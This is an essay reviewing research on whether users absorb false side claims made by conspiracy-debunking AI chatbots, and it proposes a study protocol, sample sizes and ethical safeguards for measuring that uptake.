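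A person can check a calculation by redoing it, but someone reading about the moon landings can't work out when Lunokhod 1 reached the Moon just by thinking about it. Constant errors also alert readers to a problem, while a debunker that gets about 96% of its claims right gives them no such warning. Steinbach and colleagues report no significant gain when half the feedback was wrong. That might mean that occasional errors do more harm than constant ones, but the lack of a significant gain is weak evidence, and the trial did not test a rate as low as one error in 25. The statistics chatbot seems the better guide to how readily people believe errors in side claims.

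### False memories and forgotten sources

In other studies, researchers planted false details in a conversation and then tested people on those details. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article and then assigned them to one of five conditions: reading an honest summary, reading a misleading summary, discussing the article with an honest chatbot, discussing it with a misleading chatbot, or none of these. The misleading chatbot mixed false statements with accurate ones, much as a debunker does by accident.

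Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that each condition had 36 people and that the chatbot was GPT-4o. Participants answered 15 questions about whether a given point had appeared in the original article, and five of the questions concerned the misinformation. Those who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and remembered the fewest true points. The misleading summary had a smaller effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say that it increased false memories, but Hedrih describes the increase as too small to rule out chance.

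Measuring uptake requires the comparison with people who had not seen the false details. But participants were asked where a statement came from, which doesn't show whether they believed it. People can wrongly remember reading a claim without thinking it true, or believe it while remembering that only the chatbot made it. The experiment also tested memory straight afterwards, for articles that had no particular personal importance to the participants.

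Chatbots can distort memories of events in the same way. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then questioned some of them in a simulated witness interview. The robbers had arrived on foot. In one version of the interview, a language-model chatbot suggested that they had come by car, confirmed the participant's mistaken answer and explained why the detail was important. Participants in this version formed more false memories than the others, and the researchers think the immediate confirmation may be one reason. A debunking chatbot that elaborates on its own wrong detail when the user asks about it could have a similar effect.

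Confusion about sources matters because someone who remembers that a claim came from a chatbot can discount it, or at least check it before passing it on. If they remember only the claim, they may treat it as something they have always known or read somewhere reliable. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, note that labelling a source as unreliable may help only if people recall the label when they judge the statement. On this account, a user's doubts about AI would protect them better during the conversation than a month later. None of these chatbot studies tested whether this happens with side claims.

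### Falsehoods that the AI argues for

People are not good at resisting an AI that argues for a falsehood. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, all participants started out unsure about a conspiracy theory. On average, their belief in it rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The difference of 1.5 points was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 points in favour of the conspiracy side to 1.0 point against it. However, the AI moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

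Participants also rated the pro-conspiracy AI's arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. The researchers conclude that because people cannot check facts during a conversation, a statement that looks like a fact has the same effect on them as a fact.

The 13.6-point result came from a conversation that the AI spent entirely on defending the theory, and the final question repeated the theory in nearly the same words. A side claim may get only one sentence, with no supporting argument, while the reader is thinking about something else. The result shows that a false claim can still be convincing, but it is not a good estimate of how much a typical false side claim changes belief.

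Jones and colleagues examined more closely when the truth has an advantage. Their participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was right. The researchers pooled data from four experiments, using 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and the participant could not tell from its record on earlier questions whether it was right. The AI persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

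That average depends heavily on how confident people were to begin with. The table gives the shares that the researchers' statistical model predicts.

| Confidence in first answer | Persuaded to give up a right answer | Persuaded to give up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

Zero on this confidence scale means a pure guess between two answers, so someone at 50% already leans clearly towards their own answer, equivalent to a credence of about 75 out of 100. Even so, being right gave people at 50% confidence only about one percentage point of extra protection, compared with about 17 points at 90%.

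The pattern comes from exploratory analysis, and part of the overall advantage arose because the AI sometimes abandoned a false position. Without those conversations, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, but the link with confidence became stronger. Confidence is also unreliable protection, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it.

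### Whether prior knowledge protects people

People rarely have a firm view on side claims, such as how hot the steel in a building became or when a particular rover landed. If, as these results suggest, the truth has an advantage only where people are already confident, they should be poorly protected against errors in such claims. This inference is reasonable, but it stretches a finding about contested answers to cover details nobody is contesting.

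The third experiment in the same research included a test closer to a passing detail. Some participants had no conversation and saw only one-line messages from "the LLM Assistant" that presented an answer as correct without giving reasons. The last message was always wrong and contradicted the correct answer the participant had been most confident in. It still changed 17% of people's answers, compared with about 3% expected from chance switching. Credence in the wrong answer rose by about 20 points on average. A full conversation changed 42% of answers and moved credence by 39 points.

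An AI's bare assertion can change people's beliefs, though much less than an argument does. The 20 points may overstate the effect, because the researchers picked each person's most confident correct answer, and ratings chosen for being extreme tend to drift back towards the middle. The study had no group that simply answered again, which would have shown how much of the change was drift. The message also answered a question that participants had in front of them, which made it harder to overlook than a detail in the fourth paragraph of a reply about the moon landings. But participants started out almost certain, and a reader with no view might be swayed more.

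The one-line messages showed no truth advantage, even among confident people. Jones and colleagues suggest that discussion exposes a weak position because it lets the other person probe the argument and find contradictions. Users rarely question a debunker about a side claim, so true side claims would have little chance to gain an advantage over false ones. Participants also did not become warier of an AI that had been wrong four times in a row unless the researchers told them the right answers.

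Older research on fiction gives a more direct test, because the errors in the stories are incidental. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that contained information about the real world and then take a general-knowledge test. Readers used information from the stories to answer the questions.

Fazio and colleagues then tested whether already knowing the right answer protects people from picking up errors. According to *More than true or false*, participants first answered simple questions, such as which ocean is the largest. Two weeks later they read stories that contained plausible errors about some of those facts, and then answered the questions again. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) reports that people repeated the errors even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest level of confidence. The effect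 was as large for facts they had known as for facts they had not.

This seems to contradict Jones and colleagues, who found that confident people were harder to mislead. Attention probably explains the difference. Their participants had recently committed to an answer and the AI openly disagreed with it, so they had good reason to recall what they knew. Someone following a story has no such prompt. Similarly, a person debating whether NASA faked the moon landings is thinking about the landings and can miss a wrong detail about the rover. If this explanation is right, the inference about side claims is correct but its reasoning is incomplete, because people are vulnerable both when they lack prior views and when they don't consult the ones they have.

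The comparison with fiction is limited because readers expect a novelist to invent things and may relax their guard, while a conspiracy believer arguing with a chatbot may be on the alert. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated the debunking AI as more adversarial than the pro-conspiracy one. But alertness may not be enough to keep people from picking up errors. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), a follow-up to the first story experiments, warning students that the stories contained errors did not make them rely on the stories any less. Making the stories easier did not help either, although it should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes. A debunker's simple language therefore probably won't help users notice its errors.

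The hope that people will remember a debunker's conclusion and forget the details has some basis in theory. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* raises the idea that readers who build an overall picture of a story are less likely to store its peripheral details.

### Detailed replies and trusting users

A response's detail and tone also affect how much it changes people's beliefs. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. The responses varied in how many facts, statistics and citations they contained and how confident they sounded. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also moved people's ratings but were less likely to make them switch sides.

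In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, belief did not fall further in conversations with more empirical claims. That was a correlation across conversations about different theories, whereas Wu and colleagues controlled the amount of detail in short responses to single statements. If their result carries over to debunking, an operator who asks the AI for more detail will make it more persuasive, but it will also make more claims that could be wrong. Wu and colleagues measured belief in the main statement, so it remains unknown how credible people found each detail. Their finding about tone suggests that a debunker need not sound certain to be believed.

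*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who trusted chatbots more gave more accurate answers when a chatbot's initial answer was right, and less accurate ones when it was wrong. In the statistics lessons, participants who trusted the chatbot less were better at reporting its errors. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further towards whichever side the AI took, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. These findings are all correlations, but they are consistent, and they strengthen the suspicion that the people a debunking chatbot helps most are also the most likely to believe its mistakes.

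Errors that agree with the user may be the hardest to notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students fix faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one of which was set up to endorse the student's misconceptions. Students corrected fewer of their misconceptions with that chatbot, yet 71% noticed no difference between the two. The sample is tiny and the task is remote from conspiracy theories, but the finding fits the worry that users would not question a debunking chatbot's false concession, such as a claim that someone admitted to a cover-up when nobody did.

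### Repetition, and the pull of a good explanation

A side claim can also gain credibility when the reader doesn't trust the AI. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early study by Hasher and colleagues in which participants rated the validity of statements, including the false claim that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. In further sessions two and four weeks later, they rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

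Ye and colleagues combined 182 such studies, which had 31,184 participants in total. After they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the average effect was 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings of an obscure claim on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points (an illustrative figure), they would rise by about 9 points. The effect varied a great deal between studies. Earlier research they review found that it persists when people know the relevant facts or have an incentive to be accurate, but does not reliably appear for extremely implausible statements.

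One previous encounter with a statement is enough to produce the illusory truth effect, according to *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, so a single mention in a conversation could suffice. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with the number of repetitions. An AI that repeats the same wrong detail in each round of a conversation would therefore strengthen the effect.

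These experiments use statements whose truth people are unlikely to know, so they are a fair model of many side claims. However, the researchers usually present the statements without vouching for them, whereas a debunker asserts its claims and uses them to support a conclusion. Familiarity may therefore be only part of why people believe a debunker's side claims. The estimate is still a reason to expect some effect, even among users who distrust AI.

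Side claims that explain something may be even more persuasive. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes an experiment by Johnson and Seifert in which participants read a news report about a fictitious warehouse fire. The report first attributed the fire to carelessly stored volatile materials, then retracted this. Participants acknowledged the retraction but still relied on the original explanation when they answered questions about the fire.

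One explanation is that people build a mental model of what caused what. According to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a correction that offers no alternative cause leaves a gap in that model, and people fall back on the misinformation to fill it. A good debunker therefore explains what really happened. For example, saying that a horizontal rod held out the Apollo flag is more satisfying than just denying that a breeze moved it.

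The same need for an explanation could make a false one attractive. Suppose the AI said instead that the flag was a sheet of painted metal. This is wrong, but it would resolve the puzzle that had made the person suspicious, which would give them a reason to remember it. A wrong launch date in the same reply would not explain the flag, so it would not give them that reason. No one has compared the two kinds of error in a debunking conversation, so this is a prediction from the theory, but an experiment could easily test it.

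People can accept the AI's explanation without giving up the old one. In *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, one measure of continued influence includes people who endorse both the original misinformation and the alternative. A person could therefore still half believe that the moon landings were faked and now also believe that the flag was made of metal.

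## Designing a study that measures side beliefs

Researchers have to ask people about the flag to find out whether anyone leaves a conversation believing it was metal. They can let the AI talk normally and test people on whatever mistakes it makes, or they can put mistakes into its replies at random and compare people who saw a given mistake with people who didn't.

Natural errors are more realistic, because they come in the AI's own words and on the subjects where it is least reliable. But they are rare, and users see different ones depending on what they ask. Someone who asks about the steel in the World Trade Center is more likely to read a wrong claim about steel, and probably already had opinions about it.

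Researchers can put *planted errors* in the AI's replies and randomly choose which participants see them. If the people who saw a false statement believe it more than those who didn't, the statement is the likely cause. But this requires misleading people on purpose, and an invented mistake may be more or less believable than a real one.

It makes sense to study natural errors first, because researchers can collect real mistakes to plant later. The protocol proposed below takes its parts from existing studies, but nobody seems to have published a study that combines them.

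### A protocol for natural errors

1. Recruit people who believe one of a few common conspiracy theories and record their credence in it. Randomly assign them to discuss the theory with the AI or to chat with it about something unrelated.
2. When a conversation about the theory ends, have software extract the AI's factual claims and flag any that look false. Meanwhile, the participant rates the focal belief again and does a short unrelated task.
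3. Rewrite up to three flagged claims as neutral test statements.
4. Add three true claims from the same conversation and six statements about the same subject that the AI never mentioned, three true and three false. Shuffle the list.
5. Ask the participant how likely each statement is to be true.
6. Give the same list to two matched controls who hold the same theory with similar credence. One has just finished an unrelated chat, and the other has discussed the theory without seeing the flagged claims.
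7. Have fact-checkers who cannot see the ratings decide which flagged claims were really false.
8. Test people again a week later.

The fact-checkers are essential because most of the software's flags may be false alarms. If a flagged claim turns out to be true, the study can still use it as one of its true claims.

Limiting the study to a few theories lets researchers write the unmentioned statements in advance and find controls quickly. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, found that 9/11 was the most common topic on DebunkBot's public website, with 2,910 mentions, followed by the Kennedy assassination with 2,621. The site's users were unusually educated and mostly Democrats, so the order may differ elsewhere. An AI probably knows common theories best, so researchers should add some obscure ones once the method works.

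### Turning the steel claim into test statements

In one conversation from *Just the Facts*, the AI said the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had found that the steel in the World Trade Center reached up to 1,000°C. NIST gave about that figure for the hot air in the towers, so the claim counts as false in the sample statements below.

| Type of statement | Test statement | Correct answer |
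|---|---|---|
| The AI's error | Investigators found that steel in the World Trade Center reached about 1,000°C. | False |
| The fact behind the error | Investigators found that air in the burning towers reached about 1,000°C. | True |
| A consequence of the error | Most of the recovered steel that investigators tested had reached more than 600°C. | False |
| True claim from the same conversation | Steel loses much of its strength well before it melts. | True |
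| Never mentioned, true | The South Tower collapsed before the North Tower. | True |
| Never mentioned, false | Concrete columns supported the towers' outer walls. | False |

The first statement keeps the details of the AI's claim but changes the wording, since a sentence can seem true just because it is familiar. It also does not mention the AI or use words such as "actually" that hint at the answer.

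A participant who remembers the number but not what it referred to will probably rate both the first and second statements highly. That is a different problem from believing the AI's claim. The third statement tests whether the person draws conclusions from the error. Someone might agree that the steel reached 1,000°C without having thought about it, but a person who also expects the recovered steel to show signs of great heat has absorbed the claim more fully.

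Before showing any of these statements, researchers can ask an open question, such as how hot investigators found the steel had become. It has to come first because the statements contain the figure. The open question will miss people who believe the claim but can't recall the number unprompted. But a participant who types "1,000°C" has clearly retained something, especially if few controls type the same figure.

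### What each comparison removes

Suppose people who read the steel claim give it an average credence of 63 out of 100, and controls who had an unrelated chat give it 48. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Subtracting the controls' average removes prior belief, as in the rover example, and leaves 15 points.

Some of those 15 points may have nothing to do with the sentence about steel. A person who has become less sure that 9/11 was an inside job has reason to believe anything that fits the official account, including that the fires made the steel very hot. People who discussed 9/11 with the AI but never saw the claim should have changed in the same way. If they rate it 53, the rest of the conversation accounts for 5 points and the sentence for 10. The uptake is those 10 points, and the full effect of the conversation on this belief is 15.

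The statements that the AI never mentioned reveal two other possible distortions. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, and a friendly conversation might strengthen that tendency. If so, ratings of the unmentioned false statements will rise too. The conversation might instead make people doubt everything they hear about 9/11. Suppose this doubt lowers every rating by 6 points, while reading the steel claim raises its rating by 6. The two effects cancel out, and without the unmentioned statements, researchers would wrongly conclude that nobody had absorbed the error.

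The true claims from the same conversation provide a benchmark. If belief rises by 12 points for the AI's true claims and by 10 for its false ones, people are hardly telling them apart. If it rises only for the true ones, people may be filtering out the errors, or the errors may have been less convincing. A test of only false statements couldn't show whether people distinguish true claims from false ones, because a participant who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

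The people who discussed 9/11 without seeing the steel claim may still differ from those who saw it. They may have asked about something else, and they may know less about steel or care less about it. Researchers could solve this by having software check the AI's replies before participants see them. Whenever the software flagged a claim as probably false, it would randomly keep or delete the sentence. Chance would then decide who saw the AI's natural errors, and researchers wouldn't have to invent any. The method would slow the conversation down, leave gaps if the AI later referred to a deleted sentence, and cover only errors that the software caught. Researchers would also knowingly show people claims that were probably false, so they would still need ethical approval.

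### When to ask

Researchers can ask about side claims before the conversation only if they know which errors the AI will make, as when they plant the errors themselves. Even then, asking early could change the result. In *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, people who took an extra test before the final one later reproduced misleading details from a synopsis at an average rate of 0.34, compared with 0.23 for people who didn't. The rate was nearly the same, 0.33, in a group for whom the researchers emphasized the details. An early question may therefore change the result partly by drawing people's attention to the claims it asks about. Testing can also reduce susceptibility, depending on how much time passes, so researchers can't correct for its effect by subtracting a fixed amount.

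If researchers need to know what people believed beforehand, they can test them long before the main session. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, people still picked up errors from stories presented two weeks after the first test. Alternatively, researchers can question a separate group. Jones and colleagues tested their 30 questions on 90 students and found that the share of correct answers ranged from 19% to 88%. A similar trial would identify planted errors that are too obvious or that most people already believe.

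The first test should come soon after the conversation, before people forget what they took in. But agreement at that point may reflect only a fresh memory of the AI's words. A second test a week later shows whether the belief has lasted and whether people have forgotten that it came from a chatbot.

The first test can contaminate the second, because answering a question about the steel exposes everyone, including the controls, to the false claim. Seeing it again a week later could make it more believable. Researchers can avoid this by testing a random half of the participants straight away and the rest only after a week. To follow the same people over time, they can use different statements in each test.

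Many participants won't come back for a follow-up. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up after a week on a study of invented news stories about COVID-19. Of the 4,228 people who completed the original study, 2,282 gave a valid email address and 1,738 (41%) completed the follow-up. Paid panels usually retain more people, but dropouts may still differ between groups. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues lost 5.1% of participants from the full debunking conversation, 2.4% from the unrelated chat and 0.8% from a version with a single AI message. If the people who leave are mostly those who found the AI irritating, those who remain will make the group seem more trusting than it was.

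### Recording belief, memory and source

A single scale from 0 to 100 can record both what people believe and how confident they are. Its main problem is that a rating of 50 can mean that someone has weighed the evidence and can't decide, that they have never thought about it, or that they just clicked past the question. Dollman points out that the slider on DebunkBot's website starts at 50, so anyone who doesn't touch it appears undecided. A better slider would have no marker until the participant clicks on it, and would sit next to a separate box for "I have no idea".

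A study should ask about memory and belief separately. After Greene and Murphy told participants that the news stories were fabricated, they asked whether people remembered each event, believed it had happened, both or neither. For a story about chilli peppers and the coronavirus, 22% reported a memory of it, but fewer than 5% believed it. Counting everyone who reported a memory as a believer would have overstated belief in the story more than fourfold.

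People can also misremember which side the AI took. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, beliefs moved in the opposite direction to the AI's response in 19.3% of judgements. The figure was 75% when people had misunderstood the response and 13% otherwise. Someone might read that the fires weakened the steel but think the AI said they melted it. A low rating for the AI's actual claim would then look like healthy scepticism, when the person has formed a different false belief. The open question about temperature may help catch such cases.

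After the belief ratings, researchers can ask participants where they came across each statement. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* offered mock jurors four answers: only in the trial, only in the deliberation, in both or in neither. For a chatbot study, the answers could be only in the chat, only somewhere else, in both, in neither or "don't remember". These questions have to come last because they reveal what the study is about.

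The main analysis should include everyone whose conversation contained the claim, even participants who don't remember seeing it. Some of them may not have read it, but others will have absorbed it and forgotten where it came from, which is one of the outcomes the study is meant to detect.

### Planting errors at random

To study planted errors, researchers can prepare several details about each theory that the AI either states correctly, states falsely, or leaves out. In a conversation about the moon landings, the AI might say that the Soviet Union landed a reflector on the Moon in 1970, say that it never landed one, or not mention the subject. Comparing the false version with no mention measures uptake of the error. Comparing the false version with the correct one shows what the user lost because the AI got the detail wrong.

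Researchers should randomly assign which version of each detail a participant sees, and show every version of a detail equally often. *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* similarly rotated news articles across conditions so that no condition ended up with the most believable ones.

An AI told to include a particular sentence may reword it, expand on it or leave it out. Having software insert the exact sentence and then checking the transcripts is more reliable. The easiest first experiment would use a single message, where the AI can't retract the planted error or add to it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with one tailored message and still got an estimated 79% of the effect on the focal belief. A second experiment could use a full conversation to see whether errors become more convincing when users ask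 about them.

The study should not pay people to report errors, although the statistics lessons that Stevens News describes did. A bonus is a good way to measure how well people can spot errors when they try, but in a debunking study it would prompt participants to look for mistakes that most users never think about.

### How many people the study needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect and on how much ratings vary between people. For a 5% two-sided test with 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, the usual approximation is:

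*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

With a standard deviation of 30 points and a difference of 10 points, this gives about 141 people per group. A standard deviation of 30 is reasonable for ratings like these, since standard deviations in Greene and Murphy's follow-up ranged from about 17 to 39 points, depending on the story and whether people had initially remembered it.

If 44% of conversations contain an error, as estimated earlier for the standard GPT-4o, researchers need about 320 conversations to get 141 people who saw an error. The table shows the number needed under other assumptions, which are all illustrative.

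| Assumption | People who saw an error | Conversations about the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 141 | 320 |
| Four controls for each exposed person | 88 | 200 |
| Error-prone topics, where 70% of conversations contain an error | 141 | 200 |
| One person in three drops out before the delayed test | 212 | 480 |
| Only one conversation in seven contains an error | 141 | 990 |
| Detecting a 5-point difference | 565 | 1,280 |

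Adding controls improves the study with little extra work, because controls only have to rate some statements, whereas each additional debunking conversation has to be fact-checked. Participants whose conversations contained no AI errors can serve as the controls who discussed the same theory.

Choosing error-prone topics also saves money, but it restricts the conclusion. If researchers recruit only people with obscure theories, they learn how readily those people believe errors about those theories. They would need a random sample of ordinary conversations to estimate how often users see errors. Otherwise they would greatly overstate the risk to a typical user.

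Asking each person about several errors reduces the number of people needed, if each person saw several. Averaging *k* ratings per person multiplies the required number of people by (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, where *r* is the correlation between one person's ratings of different statements. With three errors and a correlation of 0.2, the number falls from 141 to 66. But people who see any natural errors see only about 1.3 on average, so a study of natural errors can't achieve most of this reduction.

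Researchers who plant errors can use each person as their own control, which requires far fewer participants. They could prepare four false details, plant two of them, chosen at random, in each participant's conversation, and ask about all four. With the same correlation, about 57 participants in total would be enough to detect a 10-point difference, compared with 282 in two separate groups.

That figure is misleading if the aim is to learn about AI errors in general, because some errors are more believable than others. If uptake varies between errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average based on four errors has a standard error of 5 points from the choice of errors alone, however many people take part. With 20 errors, this falls to about 2.2 points. Spreading 20 or more errors across the study would therefore be better than testing the same four on thousands of people. Each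 participant should still see only one or two, because a reply full of mistakes would be unrealistic.

### What existing data could already show

Researchers could look for signs of uptake before they recruit anyone. The transcripts from the 2024 DebunkBot experiments are public and contain about 1.4 million words written by the chatbot, according to Wardle and colleagues. Fact-checkers could find false claims in the chatbot's early replies and then see whether participants repeated them later in the conversation. A participant who wrote that they hadn't known the steel got so hot would show some acceptance of the claim.

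Such cases will probably be rare because participants write so little. Dollman found that most of their messages on DebunkBot's website had fewer than 50 words, and that many of the last ones just said thanks or goodbye. If a participant doesn't repeat an error, we learn almost nothing about whether they believed it.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked participants directly what had or hadn't persuaded them, which makes the written explanations more useful. They analysed 1,058 explanations from the evidence-based conversations, using software that sorted them by theme but did not check whether the facts people mentioned were true. Matching each explanation with a fact-checked transcript might reveal people who were persuaded by a false claim.

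The best existing source may be the social media posts from the fourth study of AI arguing for and against conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues had 1,272 participants write a post about their theory before the conversation and another afterwards. Software rated how far each post supported the theory, but not whether its details were accurate. If a false claim from the AI appears in someone's second post but not their first, the person has probably picked it up and is willing to repeat it. Researchers should also search for the claim in posts by people who discussed the same theory but never saw the claim, since some would have mentioned it anyway.

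Suppose 600 people had a debunking conversation, 44% of them saw an error and 3% of those repeated it in their post. That would produce about eight cases, enough to show that the problem exists but too few to estimate how common it is. The AI models in that study also had permission to invent evidence, so their errors may not be typical. And people sometimes repeat a claim because it sounds good, without being sure it's true.

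The corrective conversations at the end of that study are another possible source, since some participants may have said in them that they had believed a claim until then.

Reusing these data raises privacy issues. Wardle and colleagues warn that people may be identifiable from what they disclosed even after researchers remove their names. About a third of the people who completed a conversation on DebunkBot's website chose not to make their data public, and researchers have to leave those conversations out.

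### Consent and correction

*Misinformation in Experimental Political Science* argues that giving participants false information creates ethical and inferential problems, and that researchers would be better off telling the truth. Radford University's *Deception in Research* (2024) allows deception only if the study has significant value and no effective alternative is feasible. These objections are another reason to study natural errors first. Planting errors is easier to justify once researchers know that people see such errors in ordinary use and that no other method can establish their effect.

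Participants should consent in advance to possibly being misled. Jones and colleagues told people in the consent form that the study involved some deception and that they would get a full explanation at the end. Costello and colleagues used the form for their conspiracy experiments to warn people that some of the information might not be accurate. A general warning might make people more careful, so that they pick up fewer false beliefs, but the effect is probably small. Greene and Murphy found that general warnings about misinformation made no consistent difference to how well people told true stories from false ones.

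In the United States, federal rules exempt some low-risk behavioural studies from full review. Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* quotes the rule that an exempt study may deceive participants about its nature or purposes only if they first agree to take part knowing that they will be unaware of or misled about them. A planted error also deceives people about the world, so researchers should ask their ethics board whether the exemption applies.

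The planted errors should be harmless. A wrong date for a Soviet reflector is acceptable, but a false claim about vaccine safety or a crime by a living person is not.

Researchers then have to correct each error specifically. Greene and Murphy showed participants the invented stories again, told them that each one was false and gave them accurate information on the subject. A week later, participants rated the truth of these stories at 18.9 out of 100, slightly lower than the 22.1 they gave invented stories they were seeing for the first time. But some errors are hard to remove. One story falsely linked the designers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a firm notorious for misusing personal data. After a second correction, 21.6% of participants still believed it.

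Many researchers may not know whether their corrections work. Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research*, found that fewer than 30% of misinformation papers reported any debriefing, and almost none tested whether it worked. A study of planted errors should ask about each error again after correcting it. The correction should cover everything the AI added when the participant asked about the error, and a person should write or check it, since another AI could introduce new mistakes.

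*On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out that online participants can close the browser before they reach the correction. The correction should come straight after the last essential question, before any optional ones. Researchers should also have a way to send it to people who leave early, and should let participants withdraw their data once they know about the deception.

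The delayed test can measure how long an uncorrected error lasts only if researchers don't correct it on the first day, which conflicts with explaining the deception promptly. Under Radford University's guidance, researchers should explain a deception as early as is feasible, preferably when participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends. An ethics board might therefore allow a week's delay for trivial errors.

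A more cautious design would correct all planted errors in the first session and use natural errors to measure how long beliefs last. Fact-checkers need a few days to confirm the natural errors anyway. Participants would get a specific correction at the end of the second test, and anyone who didn't return would get it by message. If a claim could do harm in the meantime, researchers should correct it immediately and leave it out of the delayed test.

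### What would invalidate a result

Even a large study can give the wrong answer if one of these things happens:

- The claim was not false. A fact-checker may have misread the AI or relied on an outdated source, so at least two people should check every error that the main result depends on.
- Participants looked up the answers. This would hide uptake in the people who found the right answer and might create it in the controls. Jones and colleagues told people not to use outside sources and excluded one who admitted doing so, but others may not admit it.
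- The AI corrected itself later in the conversation, or mentioned a statement that was supposed to be new. Researchers need to check the whole transcript, not just the reply that contained the error.
- The controls heard the claim somewhere else. This is most likely with theories about recent events, when a false detail can spread through the news within hours.
- Researchers chose the test statements after seeing the answers. With a dozen statements and several possible comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance. They should publish the rules for choosing statements, the main comparison and the sample size in advance.
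- The study found no significant difference and the researchers concluded that people don't absorb errors. If the estimate is 4 points and the confidence interval runs from −3 to 11, the study has not ruled out an uptake of 10 points.

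## Measuring effects on beliefs that were not discussed

Asking people about the AI's own statements can show whether they came to believe a wrong figure for the steel in the World Trade Center. But if the conversation never mentioned the CIA's past mind-control experiments, those questions can't show whether people also became less sure that the experiments happened. A correction might make people doubt claims of many kinds, including true ones. It might also change how well they judge new claims on their own, or how much they trust AI. Any of these changes could leave people with false beliefs that fact-checking the transcript would not predict.

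### Spillover to other conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence is encouraging and comes from the first of Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiments. Before and after the conversation, participants rated 15 popular conspiracy theories, including that the military keeps alien spacecraft at Area 51 and that members of the royal family had Princess Diana killed. If a participant's focal theory was on the list, the researchers left it out of that person's average.

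Among people who had discussed their focal theory with the AI, average belief in the other theories fell by 3.05 points (95% confidence interval 2.20 to 3.90). In the control group, it rose by 1.64 points. Two months later, the first group's average was still 2.46 points below its starting level.

These changes look small partly because the average rating started at about 38 out of 100, so many ratings had little room to fall. For theories that participants had initially rated above 50, belief fell by 9.4 points after the debunking conversation and by 3.3 points in the control group. The gap between the groups was still 5.3 points after two months.

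More recent evidence is weaker. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a follow-up one month after debunking conversations about the killing of Charlie Kirk. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower than in the control groups (interval 0.1 to 6.6). When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants who returned and those who didn't, the estimate fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. The conversations also had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church two and a half weeks after Kirk's death.

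The follow-up to the conversations about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump gave a clearer result. Two months later, after a second apparent attempt, the odds of believing that the truth would be hidden from most people were about half as high among those who had talked to the debunking AI. But the comparison includes only the 270 people who had believed a conspiracy theory about the first attempt. The survey also began four days after the second attempt, when nobody could be sure what officials would disclose. It therefore shows that people became less suspicious, but not necessarily more accurate.

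Spillover also may not be a gain if it comes from a general drop in suspicion, because people may then stop believing in conspiracies that really happened. In the first experiment where an AI argued for or against conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that arguing against one theory lowered belief in others, and arguing for one raised it. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the conversations changed how suspicious people were overall, rather than making them better at weighing evidence.

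### How blanket doubt can look like better judgement

Researchers can check for this by asking about true statements as well as false ones. They often measure discernment as a person's average credence in the true statements minus their average credence in the false ones. The table shows illustrative ratings for two people who gave the same answers before the conversation but changed in different ways.

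| Statement | Correct answer | Before | After: better judgement | After: blanket doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA faked the moon landings. | False | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| The royal family had Princess Diana killed. | False | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| The CIA ran experiments in mind control. | True | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Tobacco companies hid evidence that smoking is harmful. | True | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| **Discernment** | | **35** | **45** | **35** |

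A study that included only the two false statements would record the same 10-point improvement for both people. Their ratings of the true statements show that the second person lowered every rating by 10 points and is no better at telling true from false.

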